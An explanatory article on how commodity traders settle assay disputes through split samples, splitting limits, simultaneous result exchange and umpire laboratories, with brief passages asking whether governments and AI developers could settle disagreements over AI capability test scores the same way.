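# Umpire laboratories and splitting limits: how commodity traders settle assay disputes, and whether governments and AI developers could do the same

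## Why buyers and sellers both test the same cargo

When a mine ships copper concentrate to a smelter, both companies usually test the cargo for copper, and the smelter's payment depends on how they reconcile the two results. They divide one sample, send a part to each side's laboratory and keep another part sealed. If the results differ by no more than a set amount, which traders call the splitting limit, the companies average them. Otherwise, a third laboratory, called the umpire, tests the sealed part. Buyers and sellers of other ores, precious metals and farm goods use versions of the same procedure.

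Copper concentrate is what remains after a mine grinds its ore to a fine powder and removes most of the waste rock. Lewis (1993), in *Revenue Calculations and Marketing*, a chapter of an Australian handbook on mining costs, put its copper content at 18% to 38%, with most concentrates between 28% and 34%. Platts (2024), which publishes commodity prices, used the same outer limits for the cargoes behind its daily Chinese price assessment, with 25% as the base. The rest is largely iron and sulphur, with a little gold and silver and some impurities. Nobody can tell by looking whether a cargo holds 27% copper or 29%.

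The smelter wants the metal, so it pays by the metal. In the example that Lewis worked through, a tonne of concentrate with 28% copper, 3 grams of gold and 80 grams of silver earned $636 before charges, and copper accounted for $605 of that. The smelter does not pay for every gram, because it loses some copper in processing. Under the terms that Lewis gave as typical, it pays for the smaller of two amounts:

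payable copper = 96.5% of the copper content, or the copper content minus 1.1 percentage points

For a 28% concentrate, the first comes to 27.02% and the second to 26.9%, so the smelter pays for 26.9%. On a cargo of 10,000 dry tonnes, that is 2,690 tonnes of copper.

### What 0.3 percentage points are worth

Copper traded at $12,175 a tonne on the London Metal Exchange on 30 November 2026, according to Investing News Network's *Copper's Sharpest Monthly Decline Since 2011* (2026). At that price the payable copper in the cargo is worth about $32.8 million. If one laboratory finds 28.0% copper and another finds 28.3%, the difference across 10,000 tonnes is 30 tonnes of metal, worth about $365,000. The seller would be paid for all 30 tonnes, because the deduction at this grade is a flat 1.1 points. (Above roughly 31.4% copper, the percentage rule applies instead, and the seller would be paid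 for 29 of the 30.) In 1993, at the $2,250 a tonne that Lewis used, the same difference was worth $67,500.

$365,000 is only about 1% of $32.8 million, but it is larger relative to what smelters earn for their work. A difference of 0.3 points comes to $36.50 per dry tonne of concentrate. Smelters normally charge mines a fee per tonne, the treatment charge, but concentrate is so scarce that the annual benchmark for 2026 is zero. finanzen.at's *Copper price erases Nvidia rebound as investors steer clear of metals* (2026) reports the bank BMO's account of the talks for 2027. The miner Antofagasta had reportedly offered about minus $200 a tonne, which means that the smelter pays the mine, and the Chinese smelter Tongling had signalled that it might accept about minus $80. The $36.50 from a 0.3-point assay difference is nearly a third of the gap between those positions.

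A sales agreement of the miner Thompson Creek Metals, excerpted in Law Insider's *Common use of Method for Determining Final Analysis Clause in Contracts*, requires all laboratories to report copper to the nearest 0.01%. On this cargo, a difference of 0.01% is one tonne of copper, worth $12,175.

All of this money passes from one company to the other. Many in the trade regard the terms of a concentrate contract as a zero-sum game, according to *Copper concentrate marketing 101* (de Sousa, 2021), an overview by a consultant who spent almost 30 years at large mining companies. De Sousa adds that smelters probably recover a little more metal than they pay for, a surplus he calls free metal. The smelter gets more free metal if the settled grade is too low, and pays for copper it never received if the grade is too high. For impurities, it is the seller who gains from a low figure. Lewis gave a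 typical arsenic penalty of $3 a tonne for each 0.1% above 0.2%, so on this cargo a result of 0.3% arsenic instead of 0.2% costs the seller $30,000.

So the smelter and the mine each have an obvious reason not to base payment on the other's figure alone. Even if neither suspects fraud, a company that relies on the other side's laboratory takes on that laboratory's mistakes and has no way of noticing them.

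Buyers and sellers base payment on a laboratory measurement of the cargo, called an assay, rather than on how much copper comes out of the furnace. Smelters blend concentrates from several suppliers, as Lewis explains, so nobody can trace one cargo's copper to the finished metal. Waiting for the metal would also take a long time. Esbensen and Vogel (2023), in *Unsubstantiated complacency re. the “assay exchange” paradigm*, make this point about precious metals, which take much longer to refine than the parties want to wait for their money.

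### One cargo from ship to payment

Lewis gives a typical timetable for a sale of this kind. The ship loads and departs on 20 March and reaches the smelter's port on 4 April. On 6 April the smelter makes a provisional payment of 90% of the cargo's estimated value, which is about $29.5 million using the figures above and ignoring charges. That leaves a balance of about $3.3 million, which is adjusted for any correction to the grade.

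Workers weigh and sample the cargo as it comes off the ship or arrives at the smelter. The contract normally specifies the lot size, which is the quantity that one set of samples represents. If a lot is 500 tonnes, this cargo has twenty, and the parties repeat the next steps for each one. Workers also measure the moisture, because the smelter pays for dry powder and the cargo contains some water. The mine may send an inspector to watch the weighing and sampling. Lewis put the cost at about 50 US cents a tonne, or around $5,000 for this cargo, which is little compared with what a careless sample could cost.

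The sample from each lot is then split, normally into four parts that should be identical. One part goes to the buyer's laboratory and one to the seller's. The others stay sealed, for the umpire and as a reserve.

When both laboratories have finished, the companies disclose their results to each other simultaneously, so that neither can adjust its figure after seeing the other's. This step is called the assay exchange. Suppose the seller reports 28.30% and the buyer 28.00% for every lot. If the splitting limit allows a difference of 0.30 points, the companies use the average, 28.15%, as the settlement value, from which they calculate the payment. The settlement then differs from each company's own result by 15 tonnes of copper, worth about $183,000. If the limit is below 0.30 points, a sealed part goes to the umpire laboratory, and the contract determines how the umpire's result is combined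 with the other two.

The price is set last. In Lewis's timetable, the smelter uses the average copper price over June, the second month after the month of arrival, and makes the final payment on 15 July. It multiplies the payable copper by that price, deducts its charges and any penalties, and subtracts what it has already paid. The price can change the total much more than an assay can. Copper fell 15.74% in November 2026 alone, according to Investing News Network. But both companies can look up the price on a public exchange, while they have to measure the grade themselves.

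### Umpires in the mining camps

Both the sealed part and the outside assayer go back well over a century. The ordinary jobs of an assayer in the American West between 1848 and 1920 included testing prospectors' finds, sampling old mine dumps and acting as umpire for custom ore buyers, who bought ore from mines they did not own (Spude, *Men of Scope*, 2013). The usual fee was a dollar a sample. Henry Wood, who worked in the silver camp of Leadville, Colorado, tested 20 samples on a light day and once did 112. An assayer who lost the camp's trust lost his business to a competitor, and some set one sample aside, untested, in case somebody questioned their work (Mather, *The Assay Process*). *Ore Sampling Companies In Utah* describes how independent sampling companies divided the final powder into six sealed and numbered bottles: two for the seller, two for the buyer and two for the company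 to keep.

By the first decade of the twentieth century, American practice looked much like the modern one. Smelters divided the powder into four paper sacks, one each for the seller, the purchaser, emergencies and an umpire. If the two sides' results agreed within a limit that depended on the ore's value, they settled on the purchaser's result, or sometimes on the average. If not, they first repeated their own tests or swapped powders. If that failed, they chose an umpire and settled on the umpire's figure alone. In the versions that Lewis and Esbensen and Vogel describe, sides that agree normally settle on the average, and the umpire's result no longer simply replaces the other two.

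### Why honest laboratories disagree

Suppose that the buyer's laboratory tests the same powder five times and finds 28.06%, 27.96%, 27.98%, 28.02% and 27.98% copper, an average of 28.00%. The powder has not changed between tests, so the scatter comes from small differences in weighing the powder, dissolving it and reading the instrument. Random error is the part of a measurement's error that varies unpredictably from one test to the next. In the first test it was about +0.06 percentage points.

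The standard deviation expresses the typical size of this scatter in one number. To calculate it, take each result's distance from the average, square the distances and add them up, divide by one less than the number of results, and take the square root:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ] = √(0.0064 / 4) = 0.04 percentage points

Here xᵢ is each result, x̄ is their average and n is the number of results. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

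Bias is an error that pushes one party's results in the same direction every time. A laboratory that has calibrated its instrument against a slightly faulty standard might report 0.10 points too much copper in every test. Averaging 100 tests would reduce the random error from 0.04 to 0.004 points, but the bias would still be 0.10. On one 10,000-tonne cargo, a bias of that size in the settled grade is worth 10 tonnes of copper, or about $122,000. Over twelve such cargoes a year, random errors would largely cancel, but the bias would give the same company nearly $1.5 million.

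Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats the same test. In the example above, it is a standard deviation of 0.04 points. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories test the same material, and its standard deviation might be 0.10 points. The spread between laboratories is normally larger because each has its own instruments, staff and calibration, and therefore its own small bias. The buyer's and seller's results come from two laboratories, so reproducibility is the right measure for judging whether a gap of 0.3 points is suspicious, and using repeatability alone would make both results look more certain than they are.

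Two laboratories can also agree and both be wrong about the cargo, and Esbensen and Vogel base their criticism of the whole practice on this. The buyer's, seller's and umpire's parts all come from one primary sample. If the people who took it scooped up too much of the richer material, all three laboratories will report too much copper, and the companies will quickly settle on a wrong figure. Esbensen and Vogel say that contracts rarely deal with this risk and that nobody estimates its size, so managers do not know what it costs them. The two work for a sampling consultancy and an inspection company, which both stand to gain if traders worry more about sampling. Their reasoning still holds, because comparing parts of one sample cannot reveal an error that all the parts share.

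Governments and AI developers can have a similar disagreement. Both may test the same AI model, for instance for its ability to break into computer systems, and get different scores. Which score is right can matter a good deal, since a law or the developer's own policy may require action once a model reaches a certain level of ability. But unlike the mine and the smelter, they have no contract that converts 0.3 points into a sum of money, and no sealed part of a common sample for a third laboratory to test. Could they still settle their difference the way traders do, and what would have to replace the price and the sample?

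## How the sample is taken, divided and sealed

The sealed sample that goes to an umpire may weigh a few kilograms and represent hundreds or thousands of tonnes. For grain, *Sampling Rules No.124* (2025), from the London-based Grain and Feed Trade Association (Gafta), gives detailed instructions for producing it. The numbers below are for contracts dated from 1 October 2025 to 30 June 2026, because Gafta revised the rules again with effect from 1 July 2026, according to its newsletter (Gafta (2026)). Copper concentrate goes through the same stages, with different numbers.

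The buyer and seller each appoint a superintendent, an inspection company from Gafta's approved register. Inspectors from the two companies work side by side while the cargo moves. Suppose a ship carries 10,000 tonnes of wheat, the same weight as the copper cargo above.

The inspectors take small scoops of wheat, called increments. Gafta divides a cargo of this size into ten lots of 1,000 tonnes and requires at least 30 increments from each, or 300 in all. An increment should weigh no more than 1 kg, and the increments from one lot must add up to at least 30 kg, so inspectors who take only 30 must take a full kilogram each time. Each increment then represents about 33 tonnes of wheat.

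| Cargo (tonnes) | Lot size (tonnes) | Minimum increments per lot | Minimum for an example cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 500 | 20 | 200 for 5,000 tonnes |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 300 for 10,000 tonnes |
| 10,001 to 25,000 | 2,500 | 40 | 400 for 25,000 tonnes |
| Over 25,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 300 for 30,000 tonnes |

The last column follows from the others. Oddly, a cargo of 30,000 tonnes needs fewer increments than one of 25,000. The figures in the column are minimums, and Gafta asks for as many increments as practically possible.

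Many small scoops are better than one large one because cargoes are uneven. The wheat in one ship can come from hundreds of farms. Loose material also separates by size as it is heaped, with coarse pieces rolling to the edge and fine ones staying in the middle. Inspectors who took all 300 kg from the top of one hold would learn only about that part of the cargo. They therefore have to take increments at regular intervals throughout loading or discharge, and from a moving stream wherever possible, so that every part of the lot has the same chance of being sampled.

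That equal chance is easily lost. Grain tends to travel down a sloping spout in layers, so an inspector who dips a scoop into one side of the stream will catch some layers and miss others. Gafta advises inspectors to cut through the whole stream in a single motion. When grain is lying still, inspectors can push a hollow spear into it, but this is usually unsuitable where the grain is more than two metres deep. If work at the port keeps inspectors away from the hold, they should stop the work until they have drawn their increments.

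### From 300 kilograms to 3

Loading can take days, so the inspectors keep the increments in closed containers. At the end of each work period, they seal the containers and put them in a secure place that both sides have agreed on. They normally wait until they have increments from the whole cargo before mixing them into one aggregate sample, here about 300 kg.

The inspectors can mix and divide the sample with a riffle divider, a hopper above a row of narrow slots that send the grain into two boxes. To mix the sample, they pour it through, tip both boxes back into the hopper and repeat this at least three times. To make it smaller, they tip back only one box and discard the grain in the other. Halving 300 kg four times leaves 18.75 kg. Gafta warns that the divider's accuracy depends heavily on the operator, who has to spread the grain evenly across the full width of the hopper before it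 drops. If there is no room to mix 300 kg at once, the inspectors may first reduce each lot's sample, though not to less than a quarter of its weight.

Gafta requires one set of samples for every 5,000 tonnes, and each sample must weigh at least 3 kg. A set for grain has three samples, one for analysis, one for arbitration and one spare. This cargo therefore needs two sets, or six samples, which weigh 18 kg in total, so the 18.75 kg is just enough. A laboratory will then grind its 3 kg and weigh out perhaps a few grams for each test of a cargo that weighs ten billion grams.

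Because all ten lots go into one aggregate, the average can hide a bad lot. If nine lots contain 12% moisture and one contains 15%, the aggregate contains 12.3%. This may be acceptable to a buyer who pays by average quality, but much less so to one worried about mycotoxins, poisons from moulds that often contaminate only a small fraction of the kernels. When a contract sets a maximum for mycotoxins, the inspectors prepare an additional sample, which for maize must weigh at least 10 kg. Since October 2025, traders shipping to the European Union have also been able to choose a clause under which inspectors sample each hold of the ship separately. Gafta (2025) introduced the clause so that contract samples would meet EU rules on contaminants.

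Copper traders normally keep their lots apart. Each has its own pair of results, so an unusual lot stays visible.

### Who keeps the sealed parts

Gafta's rules define a sealed sample as one that buyer and seller, or their superintendents, have sealed jointly. Nobody should be able to reach the contents without breaking or removing the seal, and each seal must carry an identifying mark. The container must suit the test. If the contract guarantees a moisture level, for example, the container must be moisture-proof, because a sample that dries out no longer matches the cargo. The label gives the ship's name, the quantity the sample represents and the date of sealing, and has space for the place, the set and sample numbers and the seals.

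The number of samples and their keepers depend on the goods:

| Goods | Sealed samples | Who normally keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Grain, pulses, seeds and rice | 3 per set | Seller keeps all |
| Animal feed and biomass | 4 per set | Buyer 2, seller 2 |
| Malting barley | 2 duplicate sets of 4 | Buyer one set, seller the other |
| Fertiliser | 3 per set | Buyer 2, seller 1 |
| Molasses | 6 of about a litre | Buyer 4, seller 2 |

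Only the molasses arrangement closely resembles the copper trade, because it requires buyer and seller each to send a sample to a laboratory. For ordinary grain, one sample is analysed first and the others are kept in reserve. For animal feed, the reserve samples are used for the second and third analyses that either side may request.

Leaving every grain sample with the seller is tolerable because the containers are jointly sealed, so a seller who opens one leaves a trace. But a seal cannot stop the keeper from losing or destroying a sample, and a superintendent bears no liability for lost or damaged samples. Divided custody gives better protection. Under contracts on what the trade calls rye terms, buyer and seller each hold a set of samples when goods arrive damaged, and if one set is lost, the arbitration can go ahead on the other.

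A superintendent keeps samples not needed for analysis or arbitration for three months from the date of sealing, and must then dispose of them unless either party has given other instructions in writing. A party making a claim must send the analysis sample to a laboratory within 14 days of sealing and pass on a copy of the certificate within 14 days of receiving it. A party that misses these deadlines loses its claim unless the arbitrators decide otherwise.

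Gafta's rule 4.2 prevents a party from blocking the process by staying away. If a party sends nobody, or refuses to draw or seal samples, the other party must notify it and then call in a superintendent from a different company on the approved register. That superintendent draws and seals samples on the absent party's behalf, so the other party does not do the work alone, and the absent party pays the extra cost.

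The rule does not apply where the contract makes a quality certificate final. Some contracts give this status to a government certificate at the port of loading. In that case the government alone draws the samples, and there may be no arbitration samples.

### What the two sides share

Both laboratories now have a part of the same sample. Esbensen and Vogel separate the errors that can arise before either of them starts its analysis. The primary sampling error is the difference between the sample and the lot it came from. The secondary sampling error arises when workers divide the sample into parts that are not quite identical. With the laboratories' own errors, this gives:

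seller's result = true grade + P + D₁ + A₁

buyer's result = true grade + P + D₂ + A₂

P is the primary sampling error, D₁ and D₂ are the division errors of the two parts, and A₁ and A₂ are the two laboratories' analysis errors. P has no number because both results contain the same one. When the companies compare results, it drops out:

difference = (D₁ − D₂) + (A₁ − A₂)

When they average the results, it stays in:

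average = true grade + P + (D₁ + D₂)/2 + (A₁ + A₂)/2

The first of these is the reason for splitting a sample. If the mine and the smelter each scooped their own sample, a gap between their results could come from the scoops or the laboratories, and nobody would know which. Each could also choose a favourable handful. With a split sample they have much less to argue about, but the payment depends on the average, which still contains P.

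Suppose the copper cargo contains 27.60% copper, but the sampling machine at the smelter catches only the side of the stream where richer particles fall, so the primary sample contains 28.00%. The seller finds 28.04% and the buyer 27.98%, a difference of 0.06 points, and they settle on 28.01%. Both laboratories measured the sample accurately, but the smelter pays for 41 tonnes of copper it never received, worth about $499,000 at the price used earlier. An umpire would not have caught the error, because it would have tested part of the same sample.

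(Tests of AI models raise a related problem, because a set of test tasks is itself only a sample of what a model can do.)

According to Esbensen and Vogel, traders presumably accept this risk because they think it is symmetrical. That is reasonable for random error, but not for a machine that misses the same side of the stream every day.

### A platinum shipment

LBMA (2017), the trade association of the London bullion market, published a worked example comparing sampling errors with laboratory errors, by Peter Gaylard, a consultant who had spent about 30 years in the platinum industry. A small platinum producer sends a smelter 90 tonnes of concentrate a day in three trucks. One day's shipment contains 620 ounces of precious metals, including 367 ounces of platinum and 163 of palladium, and is worth $550,000. The smelter weighs the trucks, measures the moisture, and takes and splits the sample.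 Each company then analyses its part.

The contract allows the two laboratories to differ by 6% for platinum and palladium, 7% for rhodium, 10% for ruthenium and 12% for gold and iridium. These limits, applied to the value of each metal, come to about $35,000, or 6.4% of the shipment's value. A company's total risk is larger, because comparing the laboratories' results leaves out three other errors. Gaylard put these at 5% for sampling and sample preparation, 1% for moisture and 0.5% for weighing, which he considered typical of the industry.

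These percentages do not simply add up to 12.9%. If the errors are independent, one will often be positive when another is negative, and they partly cancel. What adds up is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. So Gaylard squared each error, added the squares and took the square root:

total error = √(6.4² + 5² + 1² + 0.5²)

= √(40.96 + 25 + 1 + 0.25)

= √67.21 ≈ 8.2%

On $550,000 that is about $45,000, or 28% more than the $35,000 from the laboratories alone. Gaylard assigned half of the risk to each party, so each party's share rises from about $17,600 to $22,500. He then repeated the calculation for each metal and got almost the same total. The extra errors raise the percentage most for metals with narrow limits, from 6% to 7.9% for platinum but only from 12% to about 13% for gold.

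Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one counts the most. Analysis accounts for 61% of the total variance, sampling for 37%, and weighing and moisture together for less than 2%. Halving the sampling error would reduce the total error from 8.2% to about 7.0%, while halving the analysis error instead would reduce it to about 6.0%. Gaylard therefore advised improving the analysis first, although he thought better sampling would also reduce the risk considerably.

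This seems to conflict with Esbensen and Vogel, who say that primary sampling usually contributes the most uncertainty. But Gaylard's 6.4% comes from the splitting limits in the contract, not from measured errors, though he described those limits as fairly typical of what laboratories achieved in practice in 2012. If the laboratories' error were only 3%, for example, the total would be 5.9% and sampling would account for 71% of the variance. The example shows how to combine errors and that a sampling error of 5% is too large to ignore, but it cannot establish which error is larger in the trade as a whole.

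The calculation also assumes that all the errors are random. Over 330 such shipments, roughly a year's output for this producer, random sampling errors of 5% would leave a typical net error of about $500,000 on $180 million of metal. A constant bias of 1%, too small to detect on any single day against a scatter of 5%, would move $1.8 million from one company to the other.

### Would one sentence in the contract fix this?

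Esbensen and Vogel propose adding one sentence to every trade contract, which they write "will solve all problems". It would require that all sampling and division follow the Theory of Sampling and that the parties document it fully. The theory is a body of work, more than 70 years old, on how to take fair samples from uneven materials.

Their article illustrates the argument with diagrams, but it gives no measurements from real cargoes and does not compare contracts with and without such a sentence. Vogel's employer, the inspection company Alfred H. Knight, also sells umpire services, so it could gain from disputes as well as from more careful sampling. The article nevertheless argues that better sampling would make umpire costs unnecessary, which does not follow from its own account. The primary sampling error drops out of the difference between the two results, so removing it would not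 keep any dispute from going to the umpire. More careful division would prevent some disputes, but the laboratories would still sometimes disagree.

The grain trade offers a partial test of the proposal, since Gafta already requires representative samples. The document states this requirement in one line and otherwise specifies how many increments (scoops) to take, from where, with which tools, and who must be present. Without these details, two inspectors could both promise a representative sample and take very different ones. Even these details may not satisfy the Theory of Sampling, under which the sample a material needs depends on how uneven the material is, because Gafta sets the same minimum number of increments for loose wheat as for loose animal feed. Gafta also does not require a superintendent to report the uncertainty of an analysis unless the parties ask for it, so a trader can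 follow every rule and still not know how large the error is.

A sentence in the contract would give the injured party something to cite, and the duty to keep records might expose a machine that missed half the stream. The sentence could not remove the remaining random error, because even a perfectly fair sample differs a little from the cargo. The companies would also still need a way to discover a breach, and comparing their two results would not reveal one.

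In the usual laboratory comparisons, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. Esbensen and Vogel explain that organisers often grind this material more finely than a commercial sample to make every portion as similar as possible. This makes the comparison a good test of the laboratories, but it won't reveal sampling errors.

Primary sampling error can be detected only by taking a second primary sample. Inspectors could put odd-numbered scoops in one container and even-numbered scoops in another, then have one laboratory test both several times. A gap larger than the usual scatter from division and analysis would point to random sampling error. This test would miss a fault in the scoop or the machine, because the fault would affect both containers. To find one, the companies need a sample taken in a different way, for instance by stopping the conveyor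 belt and collecting everything across its full width. In his platinum example, Gaylard similarly advises the producer to have its own weighing and sampling equipment, even though the contract bases payment on the smelter's. If the producer samples each day's trucks before they leave and its samples are richer than the smelter's month after month, the two companies have found a bias that exchanging assays would not have revealed, though they still have to work out whose equipment is at fault.

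## How results are exchanged and averaged

Each laboratory usually has about six weeks to test its part of the sample. A Freeport-McMoRan copper contract in Law Insider's library of clauses gives the companies 40 days from sampling to exchange results. The full contract is apparently Freeport Indonesia's *Concentrate Purchase and Sales Agreement* with P.T. Smelting. A contract from the mining company Solaris Resources, also in Law Insider, allows 45 days from the sealing of the samples. Other contracts leave the companies to agree on a date.

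The contract may also specify how the laboratories test. Solaris requires fire assay for gold and silver, and an umpire has to use the same method. The assayer melts the powder with a lead compound, and the molten lead collects the precious metals. Next, the assayer heats the lead in a porous cup, called a cupel, which absorbs the lead and leaves a bead of gold and silver. A little precious metal stays behind in the slag and the cupel, so the laboratories must correct for the loss. Suppose a sample contains 100 grams of silver per tonne and each laboratory loses 3 grams this way. If only one makes the correction, their results will differ by 3 grams in every lot, which is more than half the 5 grams Solaris allows.

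Rounding can determine whether two results fall within the splitting limit. Solaris's laboratories must report copper to the nearest 0.01%. Unrounded results of 27.896% and 28.104% differ by 0.208 percentage points, but the reported figures, 27.90% and 28.10%, differ by 0.20. That is the largest difference the contract allows, so the companies average the reported figures.

The companies normally exchange a separate result for each lot and each element. A cargo of twenty lots tested for copper, gold and silver therefore has 60 pairs of results. The companies settle each pair separately, so they may average their copper results for a lot and send its silver to an umpire. But according to Datamine's *Assay Rules*, a guide to software for mining companies, they can calculate the grade of the whole shipment only once every lot has settled. One disputed lot can therefore delay the final figure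 for all twenty.

For impurities, some contracts call for testing a composite, a single sample that combines material from all the lots, instead of testing each lot separately. Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts* includes one such contract, for lead concentrate from the Cerro Los Gatos mine. A composite greatly reduces testing, but it can favour the seller. If nineteen lots contain 0.10% arsenic and one contains 0.50%, the composite contains 0.12%, and the seller pays no penalty under the typical terms Lewis described. If the companies tested and penalised each lot separately, the seller would pay a $4,500 penalty on the high-arsenic lot.

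Now take a 500-tonne lot in which the buyer finds 27.90% copper and the seller 28.10%, under a splitting limit of 0.30 points:

difference = 28.10 − 27.90 = 0.20, which is within the limit

settlement value = (27.90 + 28.10) / 2 = 28.00%

After the usual deduction of 1.1 points, the smelter pays for 134.5 tonnes of copper. It would have paid for 134 tonnes under its own result and 135 under the mine's. Each company therefore gives up half a tonne, worth about $6,100, and neither needs to show that the other's laboratory was wrong.

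### Why both companies disclose at once

Suppose instead that the mine sends its 28.10% first. The smelter found 27.90%, but it now knows it can report 27.80% and stay within the limit. The average falls to 27.95%. If the smelter does the same for every lot of the 10,000-tonne cargo, it avoids paying for 5 tonnes of copper, worth about $61,000. A company that reports second can move the settlement value away from the first company's result by half the splitting limit, whatever its own laboratory found.

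It could also hide a real disagreement. If the smelter had found 27.70%, the 0.40-point gap should send the assay to an umpire, but the smelter could avoid that by reporting 27.80%. The comparison would then be worthless as a check, because the second figure would depend on the first.

When companies exchange results simultaneously, neither can see the other's result before reporting its own. A company can still adjust its result in its own favor beforehand, but it has to guess what the other will report, and a bad guess may send the dispute to the umpire.

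Solaris's contract lets the companies exchange results by courier or as password-protected documents by email. Each company can withhold its password until the other's file has arrived, so neither can change its figure after seeing the other's. The contract also requires each company to share an original certificate signed by its laboratory's chief chemist, which makes it riskier to report a number the laboratory never found.

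Umicore, a precious-metals refiner, offers customers two procedures in its *Guideline for resolving refining settlement discrepancies* (2024). In an assay exchange, both sides send their results at an agreed time, by email, by telephone or in person. In what Umicore calls pre-approval, the refiner sends its result first and the customer reviews it. Pre-approval suits a customer that has no laboratory and only wants to check that the figure looks reasonable. It gives a customer with its own result an advantage, because that customer sees the refiner's result before deciding whether to object.

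### When one side is late or the gap is too wide

A company that expects a bad result might prefer not to exchange it. Under Solaris's contract, if a company fails to exchange its result for a lot, the other company's result becomes conclusive. In the example above, a smelter that missed the date would have to pay on 28.10% instead of 28.00%. A company with a good reason for being late can ask for more time, and the other must consider the request in good faith.

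The mining company Gold Resource's contracts, also in Law Insider, require a warning first. A company that is ready after 45 days notifies the other, which has 15 more days to respond. After that, the ready company's result is final, except for fraud or manifest error. Both versions stop a company from blocking settlement by doing nothing, but they also let a single laboratory's result stand without the check that the exchange was supposed to provide.

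If the companies exchange results and the gap exceeds the limit, they can try to agree on a figure before going to an umpire. The Cerro Los Gatos contract requires them to consult each other first, and Datamine's *Contract Fulfilment (Assay Exchange)* lists a split by agreement among the ways to reach a final result. Agreeing on a split makes sense when the gap is only slightly too wide. If the results are 27.84% and 28.16%, the gap is 0.32 points against a limit of 0.30, and the companies may prefer to settle on 28.00% at once rather than wait for another test.

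Coal traders sometimes use a variant that Datamine calls a challenge. They average the two results if the difference is within the limit, and otherwise use the seller's. The buyer therefore gets half of a small difference but none of a large one. This saves the cost of an umpire, but it protects the buyer least when the seller's result is most likely to be badly wrong.

### Limits in real contracts

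In the table, percentages are percentage points of the concentrate's dry weight, so a copper limit of 0.3% allows results of 28.0% and 28.3%.

| Contract | Main metal | Gold (grams per tonne) | Silver (grams per tonne) | Other elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeport-McMoRan, copper | 0.3% | 0.5 | 15 | None listed |
| Solaris, copper | 0.20% | 0.1 | 5 | Arsenic, lead and zinc 0.10% each; antimony and bismuth 100 parts per million each; mercury 5 parts per million |
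| Solaris, molybdenum | 0.30% | None | None | None |
| Gold Resource, copper | 0.5% | 1.5 | 100 | Lead and zinc 0.3% each; arsenic and antimony 0.1% each |
| Gold Resource, zinc | 0.5% | 0.5 | 30 | Silica 0.5%; cadmium 0.1%; fluorine 50 and chlorine 10 parts per million |
| Erdenet, copper (2026) | No limit | No limit | No limit | No exchange of results |

Gold Resource's copper limit is two and a half times as wide as Solaris's. On 10,000 tonnes of concentrate, it allows the buyer and seller to average results that differ by up to 50 tonnes of copper, worth about $609,000. Each may then have to accept a figure that differs from its own by up to 25 tonnes. Under Solaris's limit, the difference would be at most 10 tonnes, worth about $122,000.

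The copper contracts differ much more for precious metals. Gold Resource's limit is 15 times Solaris's for gold and 20 times for silver. Richer material could explain part of this, because a laboratory's error in grams usually grows with the grade. But Dave Murray of Asahi Refining Canada, a precious-metals refiner, told a trade audience that companies mostly negotiate their limits and quite often give very little thought to what laboratories can achieve. He suspected that some limits came from older contracts.

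Some contracts allow splitting limits to be changed or set later. Solaris and its buyer's agent must review their limits from time to time, and if a limit does not suit the concentrate, either company can request a change and take any disagreement to referees. Thompson Creek's contract, also in Law Insider, leaves the limits for impurities open until the companies have agreed which impurities carry a penalty.

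### Contracts with only one result

The last row of the table has no limits because Erdenet Mining Corporation, a state-owned Mongolian company, sells its copper concentrate on a single result. The Mongolian Stock Exchange's *Trading Advertisement for Forward Contract of Mining Products* (2026) contains Erdenet's contract for 8,000 wet tonnes, auctioned in March 2026 from a starting value of about $21.8 million. An independent inspection company samples each lot of about 500 tonnes during loading at Erdenet's warehouse, analyses the sample and sends the result to both sides, who must accept it for the final payment. The buyer may send somebody to watch the sampling, and the two sides share the cost of the analysis equally.

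The inspection company divides each sample into four parts and keeps two of them for a "possible umpire analysis". The contract does not say who can ask for this analysis, how large a disagreement would justify it or how its result would affect the price. The buyer receives no part of the sample, so it would have little evidence to support a request. In August 2026 the Mongolian Stock Exchange offered another 8,000 tonnes on the same assay terms. Erdenet Mining Corporation (2026) is more explicit in its contract for molybdenum concentrate, which makes the inspector's assay "final and binding".

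The Mongolian Stock Exchange's *Regulation for Establishing and Implementing Standard of the Copper Concentrate Trading Agreement* (2025) offers a partial remedy. A buyer who disputes the quality can postpone loading and request a second test. A buyer who doesn't do so within three working days of the exchange's notice that the goods are ready is treated as having accepted the quality. Buyer and seller choose the second laboratory together. If its result agrees with the first within a tolerance set by Mongolian standards, the first test counts as satisfactory. Otherwise, the sales contract applies. Erdenet's contract has no specific rule for this, so a buyer who could not reach an agreement with the seller would have to go to arbitration in Ulaanbaatar.

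Traders call a contract like this "certificate final". Under English law, if the certificate says that the goods met the contract, the buyer has no claim against the seller, even if the certificate is wrong and the inspector was negligent, according to the law firm HFW. The standard exception is fraud, and some contracts add manifest error. A misplaced decimal point might qualify as a manifest error, but a badly calibrated instrument probably would not, because its results look normal.

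In return, both companies have a final result as soon as the inspector issues the certificate. They pay for one analysis instead of two and don't have to wait for an umpire. The seller benefits most, since it no longer has to worry about a complaint when the ship arrives. In *The Mercini Lady*, an English court cast doubt on this protection by exposing sellers to claims for goods that deteriorated after loading, despite a final certificate. The appeal court restored the earlier position, and Reed Smith (2010), another law firm, expected most traders to welcome the certainty.

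A single result is also less accurate, though the difference is modest for random error. If each laboratory's result has a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the average of two independent results has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A more serious problem is that nobody notices a large mistake. Suppose an inspector reports 28% copper in a 10,000-tonne cargo whose sample contains 27%. The buyer pays for 100 tonnes of copper that isn't there, worth about $1.2 million. In an assay exchange, the buyer's own result of 27% would have exposed the problem.

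That certainty depends on careful drafting. Lord Justice Males (2021), in *Septo Trading Inc. v Tintrade Ltd*, considered a sale of fuel oil whose terms left it unclear whether the inspector's certificate was final. The companies' email made the certificate binding unless there was fraud or manifest error. But the email also brought in BP's standard terms where these did not conflict with it, and BP's terms made the certificate binding only for invoicing, so a buyer could pay the invoice and still bring a claim about quality. The companies' dispute over which provision applied reached the Court of Appeal.

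In *R G Grain Trade Llp (UK) v Feed Factors International Ltd* (2011), Mr Justice Hamblen faced a similar question about 1,500 tonnes of Ukrainian sunflower expeller, the residue from pressing sunflower seeds for oil. The contract made quality final at loading, as certified by a Gafta-approved superintendent whom the seller chose and paid. It let the buyer appoint its own superintendent and required joint sampling, according to Law Gazette's *Rejection of goods*. It also provided for a "second analysis", according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter (2011).

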